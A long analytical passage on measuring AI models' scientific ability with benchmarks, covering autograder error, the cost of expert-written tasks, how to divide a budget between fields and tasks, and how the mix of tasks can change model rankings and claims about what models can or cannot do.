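Thresholds also magnify small grading errors. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point items and a pass mark of 7, and an autograder makes independent mistakes at the rates found in *BIABench*. An answer that deserves 6 points would receive 6.7 on average but would pass 55% of the time. An answer that deserves 7 would fail 19% of the time. If every answer in a benchmark deserved 6, the true pass rate would be zero, but the measured rate would approach 55% as the number of tasks grew. Publishing average points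 alongside pass rates would expose this problem.

### Auditing old tasks or writing new ones

An evaluator with limited expert time has to choose between checking existing tasks and writing more. The table uses the earlier standard deviation of 0.30 between tasks, an assumed standard deviation of 0.15 for grading errors, and a shared bias of 8 points, which is about the smallest overall gain in *HLE-Verified*.

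| Number of tasks | Error without the shared bias | Error with the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0 points | 17.0 points |
| 60 | 4.3 points | 9.1 points |
| 750 | 1.2 points | 8.1 points |

With 5 tasks, doubling the number would cut the total error from 17.0 to 13.3 points, while halving the bias would cut it only to 15.5. With 60 tasks, doubling the number would barely help, leaving an error of 8.6 points, while halving the bias would reduce it to 5.9. The two options reduce the error equally at about 12 tasks. The better choice in a real project also depends on what each option costs. A bias that affects two models equally matters less if the evaluator only wants to compare them.

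Auditing answers properly means having another expert solve each task independently, not just reading the key and finding it plausible. For *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of images from the life sciences, at least one other expert solved each task without seeing the original answer, and the team kept the task only if the answers agreed or the experts later reached a consensus. Each independent attempt took 16 minutes on average, including writing a justification. Long-form tasks would take far longer, since a perfect answer may take several hours.

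Auditors should also sample both passes and failures. If they recheck only failures, they will find answer keys that were too harsh, and correcting those will raise the score. Rechecking only passes, as the Institute did, will lower it. A random sample avoids both problems but has to be fairly large. If the autograder and experts disagree on 13% of pass-or-fail decisions, regrading 50 answers measures the average bias to within about 10 points, and regrading about 200 measures it to within 5.

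By the same calculation, adding new tasks to the Institute's three published biology tasks would improve its estimate more than repairing the grading would, unless the shared bias is above about 16 points. The petunia check raises the possibility that it was. If just over a quarter of the downgraded answers had fallen below the feasible level, the 86% would have been more than 16 points too high. If the other tasks had been graded just as leniently, repairing the grading in late 2024 would have improved the Institute's estimate more than doubling the number of tasks would have.

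## What expert-written tasks cost and how the cost can be cut

More tasks, more fields and more careful grading all take more of specialists' time. Premise 5 is that the gain is worth the cost. Developers rarely publish what they spend, so anyone testing the premise has to estimate the cost from hours, prizes and rejection rates.

An evaluator who wants one usable task has to recruit a specialist, who writes the problem and then the rubric. Other specialists review both. Engineers run the draft on several models to find out whether it is too easy or gives away its own answer. Many drafts fail somewhere along the way, and the surviving tasks have to carry their cost. If a draft costs w to write, r to review and t to try out on models, and a share a of drafts survives, the cost of an accepted task is:

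(w + r + t) / a

Recruitment is an additional cost. If each draft costs $400 and one in five is accepted, each accepted task costs $2,000. The true figure is lower if weak drafts are dropped before the expensive stages, as they often are.

### Hours, prizes and rejected drafts

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports over 2,800 hours of human work on 101 open-ended research questions with 2,593 rubric criteria. That is about 28 hours per question, or a little over an hour per criterion. One person drafted each question and its rubric, a second sent them back for revision until both people were satisfied, and a third did a final review. At an assumed $100 an hour, each question would cost about $2,800.

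The 28 hours may be a poor guide to the cost of a science task. The writers had a strong technical background and experience designing tasks, but they were not specialists in each question's subject, and the questions included consumer research and creative writing. A scientist who already knows the literature might write a rubric faster, but finding such a scientist takes longer, and their time probably costs more.

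Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues) offered prizes of $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The $500,000 total averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but at least 78% of them won nothing. Their writers could become co-authors of the paper. Co-authorship cost the organisers no money, and academics value it highly.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would fail. About 13,000 succeeded and went to human reviewers, and each of these questions received one to three reviews in the first round. If each review took five minutes, that round took 1,100 to 3,250 hours, or 26 to 78 minutes for every question in the public set. GPQA's non-specialist checkers alone spent over half an hour on each question. LifeSciBench had 453 reviewers and 173 writers.

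Errors missed in a quick review add to the cost later, when they have to be found and fixed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The 95% interval for that error rate is about 10% to 25%, but the paper deliberately selected questions that need several steps of reasoning, which may be more error-prone than the rest.

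Tasks from expensive writers also need checking, and a budget that ends at release leaves out the cost of later corrections. Epoch AI invited more than seventy mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and unpublished problems, and OpenAI financed it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version after a human review. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that 135 of the 350 problems were revised and 12 were removed, 42% in total.

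The cost of rejected drafts is the hardest for outsiders to estimate. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can work out what one *FrontierScience* task cost without knowing how many drafts the benchmark's difficulty filter removed.

### Writing a task and solving it

OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) gives a cost for solving one of its problems, but not for writing one. GeneBench-Pro is a set of 129 problems in computational biology. Its reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours to solve, which comes to between $4,000 and $8,000 at the $200 an hour that OpenAI assumes.

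Writing a task can take more or less time than solving it. A biologist who has just spent a year on an experiment could turn it into a question in an afternoon, because the experiment has already supplied the answer. The AI Security Institute's long-form tasks may well take longer to write than to solve, because the rubric has to cover every sound answer.

An evaluator who wants a human baseline must also pay experts to solve the tasks. Suppose three experts each attempt 60 tasks, at 30 hours per task and $200 an hour. They would work 5,400 hours in total and cost $1.08 million. If the tasks cost $2,000 each to write, the baseline would cost nine times as much as writing them. This may help explain why *FrontierScience* has no human scores. An audit in which a second specialist solves each task independently would also be expensive, at $360,000, or a third of the cost of the baseline.

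### What schools paid for hands-on science

American schools faced these costs in the 1990s. *The Cost of Science Performance Assessments in Large-Scale Testing Programs* used a field trial with more than 2,000 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils to estimate the cost of developing, running and scoring practical tasks. The tasks cost far more than multiple-choice tests for the same testing time, and about three times as much as open-ended writing tests. The gap with multiple choice was even wider when both kinds of test had to give equally reliable scores for each pupil. This fits the finding by Shavelson's group that a reliable score took about 23 tasks.

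Solano-Flores and Shavelson (1997), in *Development of Performance Assessments in Science*, describe the effort that went into developing their tasks. In one task, pupils find out which of three soap solutions makes the longest-lasting bubbles. The bubbles had to burst soon enough for pupils to repeat the test several times. They also had to last for similar times within each solution and clearly different times between solutions, with no overlap. The team mixed and tested about a hundred formulas to find three that worked. For another task, on shadows and the Earth's rotation, the team needed a van to carry 15 kits.

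Tasks for language models need no physical equipment or transport, but much of the development work is the same. The team tried each task on one or two pupils and then on 15 to 20, revised it, and started again. These trials revealed faults that nobody had predicted. In a task about floating and sinking, the team had labelled bottles with random consonants, and some pupils took S, M and L to mean small, medium and large. A trial run on a model can reveal the same kind of accidental clue. A better scoring system could also require a change to the equipment, which could then require a new answer sheet. Similarly, adding a requirement to a rubric can mean rewording a long-form task.

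To save time, Solano-Flores and Shavelson built a template, called a shell, with step-by-step instructions for writing experiments that compare several objects. *On the development and evaluation of a shell* (Solano-Flores, 1999) reports a trial that produced two parallel assessments. Such a template helps a school write a new version of last year's test, but the new task resembles the old one by design. In a test of scientific capability, it would increase the number of tasks much more than their variety.

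### Dividing a budget between fields and tasks

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between adding new fields and adding tasks to existing ones. Let c_F be the cost of adding a field, which includes finding specialists, training them and checking the autograder on a new kind of answer. Let c_T be the cost of one accepted task. With F fields and n tasks in each, the budget B is F × (c_F + n × c_T).

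The error of the overall score depends on the between-field variance V_F and the within-field task variance V_T. Replacing F with B / (c_F + n × c_T) in the earlier formula gives:

SE² = (c_F + n × c_T) × (V_F + V_T / n) / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on n. One, n × c_T × V_F, grows as n grows, and the other, c_F × V_T / n, shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when:

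n = √[(c_F / c_T) × (V_T / V_F)]

Suppose that opening a field costs $10,000, which is a guess, and that each task costs $2,000, which would pay for the 28 hours in *ResearchRubrics* at roughly $70 an hour. With the same assumed variances as before, 0.02 between fields and 0.07 within them, the best number of tasks per field is √(5 × 3.5), or about 4. The table shows what $180,000 would buy at these prices.

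| Fields | Tasks per field | Total tasks | Standard error of the overall score | Standard error of one field's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.077 | 0.265 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.061 | 0.132 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 0.087 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 0.104 | 0.042 |

Writing 40 tasks in each of two fields produces twice as many tasks as writing 4 in each of ten fields, but the error is 70% larger. A funder who compared the two plans by their number of tasks would choose the worse one, unless the evaluator wanted to make a claim about only those two fields.

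An evaluator does not need to match the best number of tasks per field exactly. Using six fields of ten tasks instead of ten fields of four raises the overall error by only about a tenth and makes the separate field scores much more useful. It is also safer when the variances are uncertain. If the between-field variance were 0.005 instead of 0.02, the best number of tasks per field would be about 8, and six fields of ten would have a lower overall error than ten fields of four.

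At the best value of n, the error reduces to a simple sum:

SE = [√(c_F × V_F) + √(c_T × V_T)] / √B

In the example, the error is the sum of 0.033 from the $10,000 cost of opening each field and 0.028 from the $2,000 cost of writing each task. Even if tasks cost nothing to write, 0.033 would remain, so cheaper writing alone can remove slightly less than half of the error. Halving the error by spending more would take four times the money, or $720,000.

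Even the best plan for $180,000 has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, after accounting for the fact that it covers only ten fields. That is too wide to rank models of similar ability by their separate scores, but narrow enough to distinguish a model that succeeds at a quarter of scientific tasks from one that succeeds at two-thirds.

### Asking researchers for their own work

Tasks cost less to produce if scientists contribute problems they have already solved in their research. Terminal-Bench-Science, led by researchers at Stanford University, collects tasks this way. A contributor proposes a piece of computational work and, if reviewers approve it, turns it into a self-contained task with data and automatic tests. In one task, an AI agent has to sort 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite images and an expert's written rules. The automatic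 tests replace a rubric and an autograder, which avoids disputes over how many points an answer deserves.

Terminal-Bench, which runs the benchmark, received 920 task proposals for the first release, in August 2026. Reviewers approved 464, contributors submitted 386 finished tasks, and 70 made it into the benchmark. Each task had to satisfy a reviewer from the field, a technical reviewer and a final quality checker to be included. In total, 376 people from 22 countries contributed proposals, reviews or tasks.

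The organisers pay little for this work, but contributors still have to do it. They built 5.5 tasks for each one in the release. Assuming each task took 20 hours to build, they spent 110 hours per published task, which would cost $11,000 at $100 an hour. An evaluator who had to pay that instead of $2,000 per task would need about $470,000 to match the precision that $180,000 bought in the example. Some of the other 316 tasks may appear in later releases, which would lower the cost per published task.

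Running the tasks also costs money. The costs for the 17 models on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page add up to about $64,000, or $900 per task. Unlike the cost of writing, this total grows with every new model. Each model attempts each of the 70 tasks three times. The top score of 68.1% is listed with an error of 3.2 points, which is correct only if the 210 attempts are independent. If a model always passes or always fails a given task, the standard error for a random sample of 70 tasks would be 5.6 points.

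A more serious objection concerns who contributes and what they may submit. Terminal-Bench called for tasks whose outputs a program can check and excluded open-ended work such as forming hypotheses and reviewing literature. Every task is computational, so a biologist whose best work is at the bench has little to contribute. Contributors also need the skills and time to build tasks, which probably favours some kinds of science over others. The first release has 19 tasks from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical and mathematical sciences, 9 from engineering and 8 from the Earth sciences.

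Models have also improved quickly on the tasks. The target in the call was for models to complete only 10 to 20% at release, and the best model in the August results, Claude Opus 5, completed 30%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, completed 68.1%. If a set of tasks stays difficult for only a few months, its developers have to keep replacing them, and the $180,000 in the example becomes a recurring expense. Terminal-Bench's developers plan for this by adding and retiring tasks in regular releases. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's level, rather than find tasks that the newest models fail, can keep the old tasks for longer.

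### Making questions from papers and data

Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead of specialists to write the tasks in *ResearchQA*. They reasoned that survey articles, in which researchers review the work in their field, already contain expert judgements about what matters. They collected about 54,000 surveys, and GPT-4.1 mini turned sections of them into 21,400 questions in 75 fields and wrote about 160,000 rubric items to go with the questions. At $2,000 each, 21,400 expert-written tasks would cost about $43 million.

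The team paid 31 annotators, nearly all doctoral students, $25 an hour to check a sample. They rated 96% of the questions as at least slightly likely to reflect what researchers want to know, and judged that 87% of the rubric items deserved a sentence or more in an answer. These are good results for such a cheap method, but the annotators came from only eight fields, and 15 of them worked in natural language processing. For most of the 75 fields, no specialist has checked the questions or rubrics. Having a specialist spend 15 minutes on each of the 3,700 test questions would take 925 hours and cost about $23,000 at the same rate. Recruiting specialists from all 75 fields would be harder, and the expense of doing so is the fixed cost in the budget formula.

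Grounding the rubrics in surveys seems to help. When the model wrote rubrics from the question alone, 11% of the items were empty, wrong or unclear, the highest rate of the three methods in the study, and some required papers that do not exist. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a model writing training rubrics from the prompt alone tends to focus on clarity and coherence and leave out the specialist facts that determine whether an answer is good. In their method, the model searches for evidence before it writes the rubric. They tested the rubrics by training models with them, which does not show that the rubrics would give fair marks in an evaluation. Scientists could also edit a model's draft, although Sharma and colleagues avoided this because they worried that a draft would anchor the reviewer.

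Grading is another weakness of *ResearchQA*, because GPT-4.1 mini also marked the answers. It rated 26.0% of rubric items as completely covered, compared with 12.3% for the human experts. The average marks differed by only 0.11 on a scale of 0 to 4, so the disagreement affects the extreme marks much more than the overall score.

Another method builds tests from existing questions instead of writing new ones. For *SciCustom*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gathered a large collection of scientific questions and answers and trained a small model to label each with the concepts it involves, from a list of 642. When a user requests a test of a subject such as organic chemistry, several language models vote on which concepts are relevant. The program then finds matching questions, picks a representative sample and converts them to multiple choice.

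Gu and colleagues tested whether *SciCustom* ranks models in the same order as expert-made tests. They ran ten models on both kinds of test for 11 topics in chemistry and healthcare. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship, ranged from 0.42 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. The median was 0.21 for GPQA Diamond and 0.11 for questions that GPT-5 wrote without any data. In 8 of the 11 topics, the same model had the highest score on *SciCustom*'s test and the experts' test.

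With only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the result for any one topic is weak evidence, though the pattern across all 11 is more convincing. The lowest correlations may reflect the experts' tests as much as *SciCustom*. In materials science, *SciCustom*'s correlation was only 0.42, but two expert-made tests had a correlation of 0.31 with each other.

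The study cannot show whether *SciCustom* could replace long tasks, because the expert tests in the comparison also consist of short questions. The method ranks models but does not measure how often they would succeed at real work. Its data come from public sources that models may have seen in training. Three master's students checked 50 of its chemistry questions and gave them an average of 0.92 out of 1 for correctness but only 0.7 for relevance to the topic, so a fair number of the questions tested something else.

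Mathematicians can go further, because a program can often check a mathematical answer. *EternalMath* (2026) uses language models to turn published theorems into problems and then runs code to verify the answers, so people only have to audit the results. The paper contrasts this with the $500,000 in prizes for Humanity's Last Exam. Few other sciences have theorems from which a program can generate a new problem and its exact answer.

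### Making answers cheaper to check

Simulated data offer other sciences some of the same advantage. In each GeneBench-Pro problem, an AI agent receives a messy data set and a short description of an experiment, and must estimate a quantity. OpenAI generated the data with a simulation, so it knows the true value. A program can mark the answer without a rubric, and the answer key cannot contradict the facts the way many keys in Humanity's Last Exam did.

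A question with a known answer can still be unfair, because two competent analysts may make different reasonable choices and get different numbers, and a sloppy analysis may reach the right number by luck. OpenAI adjusted each problem so that reasonable choices led to accepted answers and plausible mistakes did not. It then read the agents' attempts to look for shortcuts. The care this took suggests that simulation saves more on settling grading disputes than on writing problems.

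OpenAI also sent 82 of the 129 problems to outside experts, who judged whether the problems were realistic, whether the data could support the target answer and whether the methods were suitable. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, passed 28.7% of the problems, or 31.5% in a mode that uses more computing power. OpenAI expected that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of 2026, so these tasks may not stay useful much longer than Terminal-Bench-Science's.

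The main weakness of simulated data is that they contain only the complications their creators thought of. One of the reviewers, Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, noticed that most agents failed on discrepancies in the data, such as samples with swapped ancestry labels. In a simulation, someone adds such faults on purpose. A model could learn to search for the usual planted faults without becoming much better at noticing the unplanned ones in real data. Evaluators could test this by giving models some real data sets whose faults were discovered later and comparing the scores with those on simulated data.

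In pure mathematics, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses one program, Comparator, to check proofs for all its problems, which are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. The problems were free, and each new one adds little to the cost of checking. An earlier FrontierMath collection of open problems needed a separate checking program for each, and in July 2026 FrontierMath removed two problems because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. But nobody knows in advance how many open problems have a solution within reach. FrontierMath estimated that 10 to 40% of the earlier collection is unsolvable, so a perfect model might score anywhere between 60 and 90% on it. The saving also doesn't extend to laboratory protocols, which no program can check the way Comparator checks a proof.

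### New coverage or more of the same

Every question in *ResearchQA* asks for the same kind of work, which is to explain what the literature says. The pipeline also removed questions on which experts would probably give varied answers. Yet both error terms in the budget formula are almost zero for *ResearchQA*, because it has thousands of questions across 75 fields.

The results suggest that this kind of work differs little between fields. The best system, Perplexity's research agent, covered between 72% and 78% of the rubric items in each of seven broad domains, from medicine to the humanities. These averages over many fields hide some of the variation, but the range is much smaller than the 62-point gap between GPT-5's scores on two kinds of chemistry problem in the study by Song and colleagues. If F counts kinds of work instead of fields, *ResearchQA* has an F of 1. Assuming a variance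 of 0.02 between kinds of work, its 21,400 questions would leave a standard error of about 14 points for a claim about science as a whole, which is larger than the error from 40 expert-written tasks of ten different kinds.

Gu and colleagues used *SciCustom* to build a test on pericyclic reactions, a class of organic reactions that had no benchmark of its own, and experts agreed that the concepts it ranked highest were the relevant ones. An evaluator could build tests on other narrow topics in chemistry or biomedicine this way at almost no cost. However, *SciCustom* sorts existing questions, so it can't cover a topic nobody has written questions about. Its list of concepts also leaves out mathematics and theoretical physics, and some of the listed concepts have little data.

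Terminal-Bench-Science and GeneBench-Pro add kinds of work that short questions miss, such as noticing that a data set is faulty or fitting a model to noisy measurements. People still design the tasks in both, and the savings come from donated time and automatic marking. Cheap tasks are therefore concentrated where papers, data or checkable answers already exist. Planning a laboratory procedure, as in the AI Security Institute's long-form tasks, and choosing which hypothesis to pursue have none of these advantages.

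Questions about the literature and routine chemistry problems cost so little that an evaluator can spend nearly all of the $180,000 on specialists in the kinds of work that no pipeline produces, at about four tasks each.

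## How the choice of tasks changes the conclusion

In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the available credit on MedChemBench and 40.8% on LabBench, two tests of how well a model decides what a laboratory should do next. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, which tests whether models can read molecular structures, interpret experimental results and choose which compounds to test. Its 99 cases come from 117 papers and patents (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score*, 2026). Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built the 20 tasks in *LabBench* from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics that models are unlikely to have seen online. The model gets the records that existed at a decision point and earns credit for matching the decision the laboratory made.

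Several things could explain the 42-point gap. Published papers present evidence more tidily than laboratory records do, and models may have read them in training. Reilly and colleagues, whose company offers to produce such tasks for others, also reworked any task that a model passed trivially. Both scores may be accurate, but someone who saw only one would trust the model in a laboratory much more or much less than someone who saw only the other.

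### Four kinds of claim

People use task results to support four kinds of claim, and each needs different coverage.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do some task of this kind | One sound success | A grading error, or an answer the model saw in training |
| Its typical level is X | Tasks from across the whole kind, in sensible proportions | A lopsided mix of tasks |
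| Model A is better than model B | Results for both on the same tasks, including any type on which their order might differ | A lead that depends on the mix |
| No task of this kind is within the model's reach | Failures across the whole kind, after many attempts with good prompts and tools | One success |

Coverage hardly matters for showing that a model can do something, because one protocol that works in a laboratory is enough. However, one success is little evidence of reliability. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts can do the task, but it would be of little use to someone who could not pick out the one good answer.

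The hardest claim to support is that a model can do no task of a given kind, because it covers every such task, including those that nobody has written. Evaluators often infer this claim from a low score. GPT-5.2 solved 25% of the *FrontierScience* research tasks. This score indicates how well it does on difficult research problems, but it also shows that the model can solve some of them.

### What 750 life-science tasks found

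The benchmark *LifeSciBench* is large enough to show how each claim changes with the choice of tasks. OpenAI developed it with Tacit Labs, which coordinated the scientists, and published it in June 2026. The team surveyed practising life scientists about the work they do most often and grouped the answers into seven workflows. Then 173 specialists, all with a PhD and at least two years of experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry, wrote 750 tasks.

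The accepted tasks went through an average of six rounds of automated review and at least two rounds of expert review. Their rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, or about 25 per task. A separate group of 453 reviewers, 97% of them with doctorates, then rated the tasks for realism, the skills tested, scientific grounding and overall usefulness. On each of these four measures, more than 96% of the ratings were favourable. The reviewers did not solve the tasks, so there are no human scores to compare with the models' scores.

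The five models tested could search the web but had to give a single final answer, without asking for clarification. An answer passed if it earned 70% of the rubric points. The pass rates were 36.1% for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, 25.7% for GPT-5.5, 23.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20.7% for GPT-5.4 and 13.0% for Grok 4.3.

These totals hide large differences between types of task. The table combines the paper's figures with those in OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026).

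| Tasks | GPT-Rosalind's pass rate | GPT-5.5's pass rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 36.1% | 25.7% | 10.4 points |
| Text only | 45.1% | 29.9% | 15.2 points |
| With files or links | 28.1% | 21.9% | 6.2 points |
| Translation | 57.7% | 36.8% | 20.9 points |
| Scientific communication (9 tasks) | 71.1% | 56.3% | 14.8 points |

Translation here means connecting laboratory results to the treatment of patients. In one such task, the model is given a description of experiments on mice with human immune cells in their brains and must judge whether the results are enough to support an antibody treatment for Alzheimer's disease. GPT-Rosalind did much worse on analysis, where it passed 30.3% of the tasks. In one analysis task, the model is given gene-activity data from a slice of a cervical tumour and must sort the tissue into four groups, name the main cell type in each, and recommend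 a targeted therapy.

Suppose an evaluator ran GPT-Rosalind once on each of five of these tasks, drawn at random from a single workflow. The model would have about a 64% chance of passing most of them if the workflow were translation, but about a 17% chance if it were analysis. The evaluator would probably report that the model usually succeeds if the tasks came from translation, and that it usually fails if they came from analysis.

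The model's score on a very large set of translation tasks would settle near 58%, 22 points above its score on the whole benchmark. Using such a set would also double GPT-Rosalind's apparent lead over GPT-5.5. That lead would be about two and a half times as large on a text-only set as on a set with files or links.

GPT-Rosalind's pass rate would also have been different if OpenAI had filtered the benchmark by difficulty. All five models failed 171 of the tasks on every attempt. If OpenAI had removed these tasks as unreasonably hard, the same answers would have given GPT-Rosalind a pass rate of 47%. On a subset of 261 hard tasks, every model passed each task less than one time in five, so GPT-Rosalind's pass rate there was below 20%. About 61% of those 261 tasks came from two workflows, analysis and design. Selecting the hardest tasks may therefore change the kind of work a benchmark measures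 as well as its difficulty.

OpenAI built the test and makes three of the five models, and the paper includes a caution about this. OpenAI also chose the workflows and set the pass mark, and it offers access to GPT-Rosalind. The paper describes a comparison between automated and expert grades but gives no agreement figures. These issues matter most when scores from different companies' models are close. The 2-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is already smaller than the margin of error, which is about 3 points for 750 tasks if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5.

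Although GPT-5.5 and Gemini were nearly level overall, Gemini alone had the highest score on 214 tasks. If all five models were equally good, each would still have led on about 150 by luck. But Gemini's wins were more common on some difficult tasks with exact outputs, such as designing DNA constructs, and luck is a less likely explanation for that pattern. A scientist who mainly needs such outputs could reasonably prefer Gemini for this advantage, which the overall ranking doesn't show.

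### How the mix can reverse a ranking

GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5 both with and without files, so no mix of those two types of task could put GPT-5.5 ahead. The mix can decide the ranking when each model is better at something. Suppose that model A scores 0.70 on text-only tasks and 0.30 on tasks with files, while model B scores 0.60 and 0.45. If a share w of the tasks is text-only, their overall scores are:

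A = 0.70w + 0.30(1 − w)

B = 0.60w + 0.45(1 − w)

| Share of text-only tasks | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.57 | A |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.54 | Tie |
| 47%, as in LifeSciBench | 0.49 | 0.52 | B |

The models tie when 60% of the tasks are text-only because B's lead on tasks with files (0.15) is one and a half times A's lead on text-only tasks (0.10), so it takes one and a half times as many text-only tasks to balance it. The ranking can therefore change with the proportions of the two task types even though the models stay the same, and testing on more tasks in the same proportions would not reveal this.

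An evaluator with a lopsided set may not notice the problem. If 80% of a set of 60 tasks are text-only, just 12 come with files. If the difference between the models has a standard deviation of 0.30 from task to task, B's 15-point lead on those 12 has a margin of error of about 19 points. The result would suggest that B is better with files, but the evaluator could not rule out chance. With 30 tasks of each type, the margin on files would fall to about 11 points, which is small enough to detect the lead.

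Real leaderboards show similar changes of order, although the gaps are often small. Edison Scientific tests whether agents can rebuild the analyses behind published computational biology papers. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led that test with 0.523, and GPT-6 Astra came fourth with less than 0.5. On BioMysteryBench, which also tests agents on biological data, GPT-6 Astra came third with 79.26% and Gemini 4 Argon sixth with 76.30%, according to Vals AI (2026). These percentages fit 270 graded attempts per model, which would put the two models eight successes apart, so chance may explain part of the reversal. A laboratory choosing between the models should still not rely on either leaderboard alone, even though both would count as tests of computational biology.

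The choice of tasks can also change which of two successive versions of a model scores higher. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra on several sets of difficult biology questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher on virology and modestly higher on human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio described the changes as mixed, but an evaluator would have reported progress using only the virology questions or a decline using only the molecular biology questions.

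Comparisons are less reliable when the models have not all been tested on the same tasks. Edison Scientific hides nine entries on a leaderboard that averages 15 separate tests of scientific skills, because those models had taken fewer than 14 of the tests. The rule is sensible, but even one missing test can matter. The top two entries, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, averaged 0.609 and 0.583 on 14 tests each. If GPT-5.2 scored 0.39 below its average on the fifteenth, that average would fall by 0.026, which is its entire lead.

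### Questions, advice and finished designs

The AI Security Institute's results from December 2025 show how much the type of task matters within biology and chemistry. The institute had two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Experts with a PhD or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The best models scored about 60% higher than the biology experts, which works out to a score of around 61%. On troubleshooting questions, which describe an experiment that has gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best score was almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

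A model first beat experts at troubleshooting from text in mid-2024, but none beat them at troubleshooting from photographs of laboratory work until mid-2025. This fits the LifeSciBench finding that models do worse with files than with text alone.

Designing a complete plasmid was harder still. A plasmid is a small circle of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. To design one, a model must find the right DNA sequences, join them in the right order and save the result in a usable file. Models could find sequences in online databases even when the instructions did not name them, but they struggled with the whole job and sometimes put the pieces in the wrong order.

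The question results alone would suggest that models had overtaken specialists in biology, while the plasmid results alone would suggest that they could not finish a basic design job. Each conclusion was fair for the tasks it was based on. Six months later, LifeSciBench found a similar weakness with different tasks. GPT-Rosalind passed 24.0% of the tasks that required an exact sequence or chemical structure and 27.3% of those that required a DNA construct. OpenAI notes that such tasks leave less room for small mistakes, which may account for some of the difference. The strict marking seems reasonable, however, because a plasmid with its parts in the wrong order will not work.

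The comparison with experts also depends on how hard the questions are for people. If experts score 38% and a model scores 61%, the model's score is 60% higher in relative terms. On one of the Institute's three image-based tasks, experts scored 64%, so even a perfect model's score would be only 56% higher. Readers therefore also need the absolute scores to tell which tasks models are strongest on.

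Most of these tests use difficult tasks or published material, but laboratories also need help with ordinary work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work, which includes failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Scientists tend to publish their clearest images, so a model could read published figures well and still misread less clear, unpublished ones.

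The routine tasks measure abilities that a harder benchmark would not. A model that cannot choose the best next experiment might still save a technician hours by reading results correctly. A model that does well on unusual research problems might also make mistakes on common ones, and a set filtered for difficulty would contain too few common problems to reveal those mistakes.

### Claims that a task is out of reach

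LabBench at first seems to be strong evidence that some decisions are beyond current models. Reilly and colleagues ran five leading agents once on each task and graded them on 406 criteria. All five agents failed 182 of the criteria, including all 13 about which experiment should come first. Agents met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank.

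The team then selected five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had without giving the answer. The model then got all five decisions right. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. After the team added an instruction to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a causal factor from a non-causal one, the model's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

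This result shows that the model could make the decisions with help, and it is good evidence that the model had the necessary biological knowledge. It does not show whether the model could make them alone. Whoever wrote the hint knew which consideration mattered, and noticing that is a large part of a scientist's judgement, so the original failures are still good evidence about unaided performance. The hints were also tested on only five tasks, with one run each, which is too few to show how often such help would work.

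Failures also rule out less than people tend to assume. If a model fails n randomly chosen tasks and passes none, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With five failures, the model could still succeed on up to 45% of such tasks. With 60 failures the limit is about 5%, and with 300 it is about 1%. LabBench has 13 first-experiment criteria, and failing all of them would give a limit of 21% even if each criterion came from a separate task. A larger set lowers the limit, but never to zero, and the model could still succeed on kinds of tasks that were not sampled.

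Repeated runs matter more for showing that a model cannot solve a task than for measuring its typical performance. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. An evaluator who wants to say that the model cannot solve the task needs many more than ten runs, and should also try different prompts and tools.

The 171 LifeSciBench tasks that no model passed should be interpreted with similar caution. OpenAI identified them by looking at the results, so the models' failure on all of them isn't evidence about a wider kind of task. The models also had only one turn to answer, while a scientist could have pointed out an error and asked for another try. Some failures were close, since GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on 109 of the tasks that it passed less than a fifth of the time.

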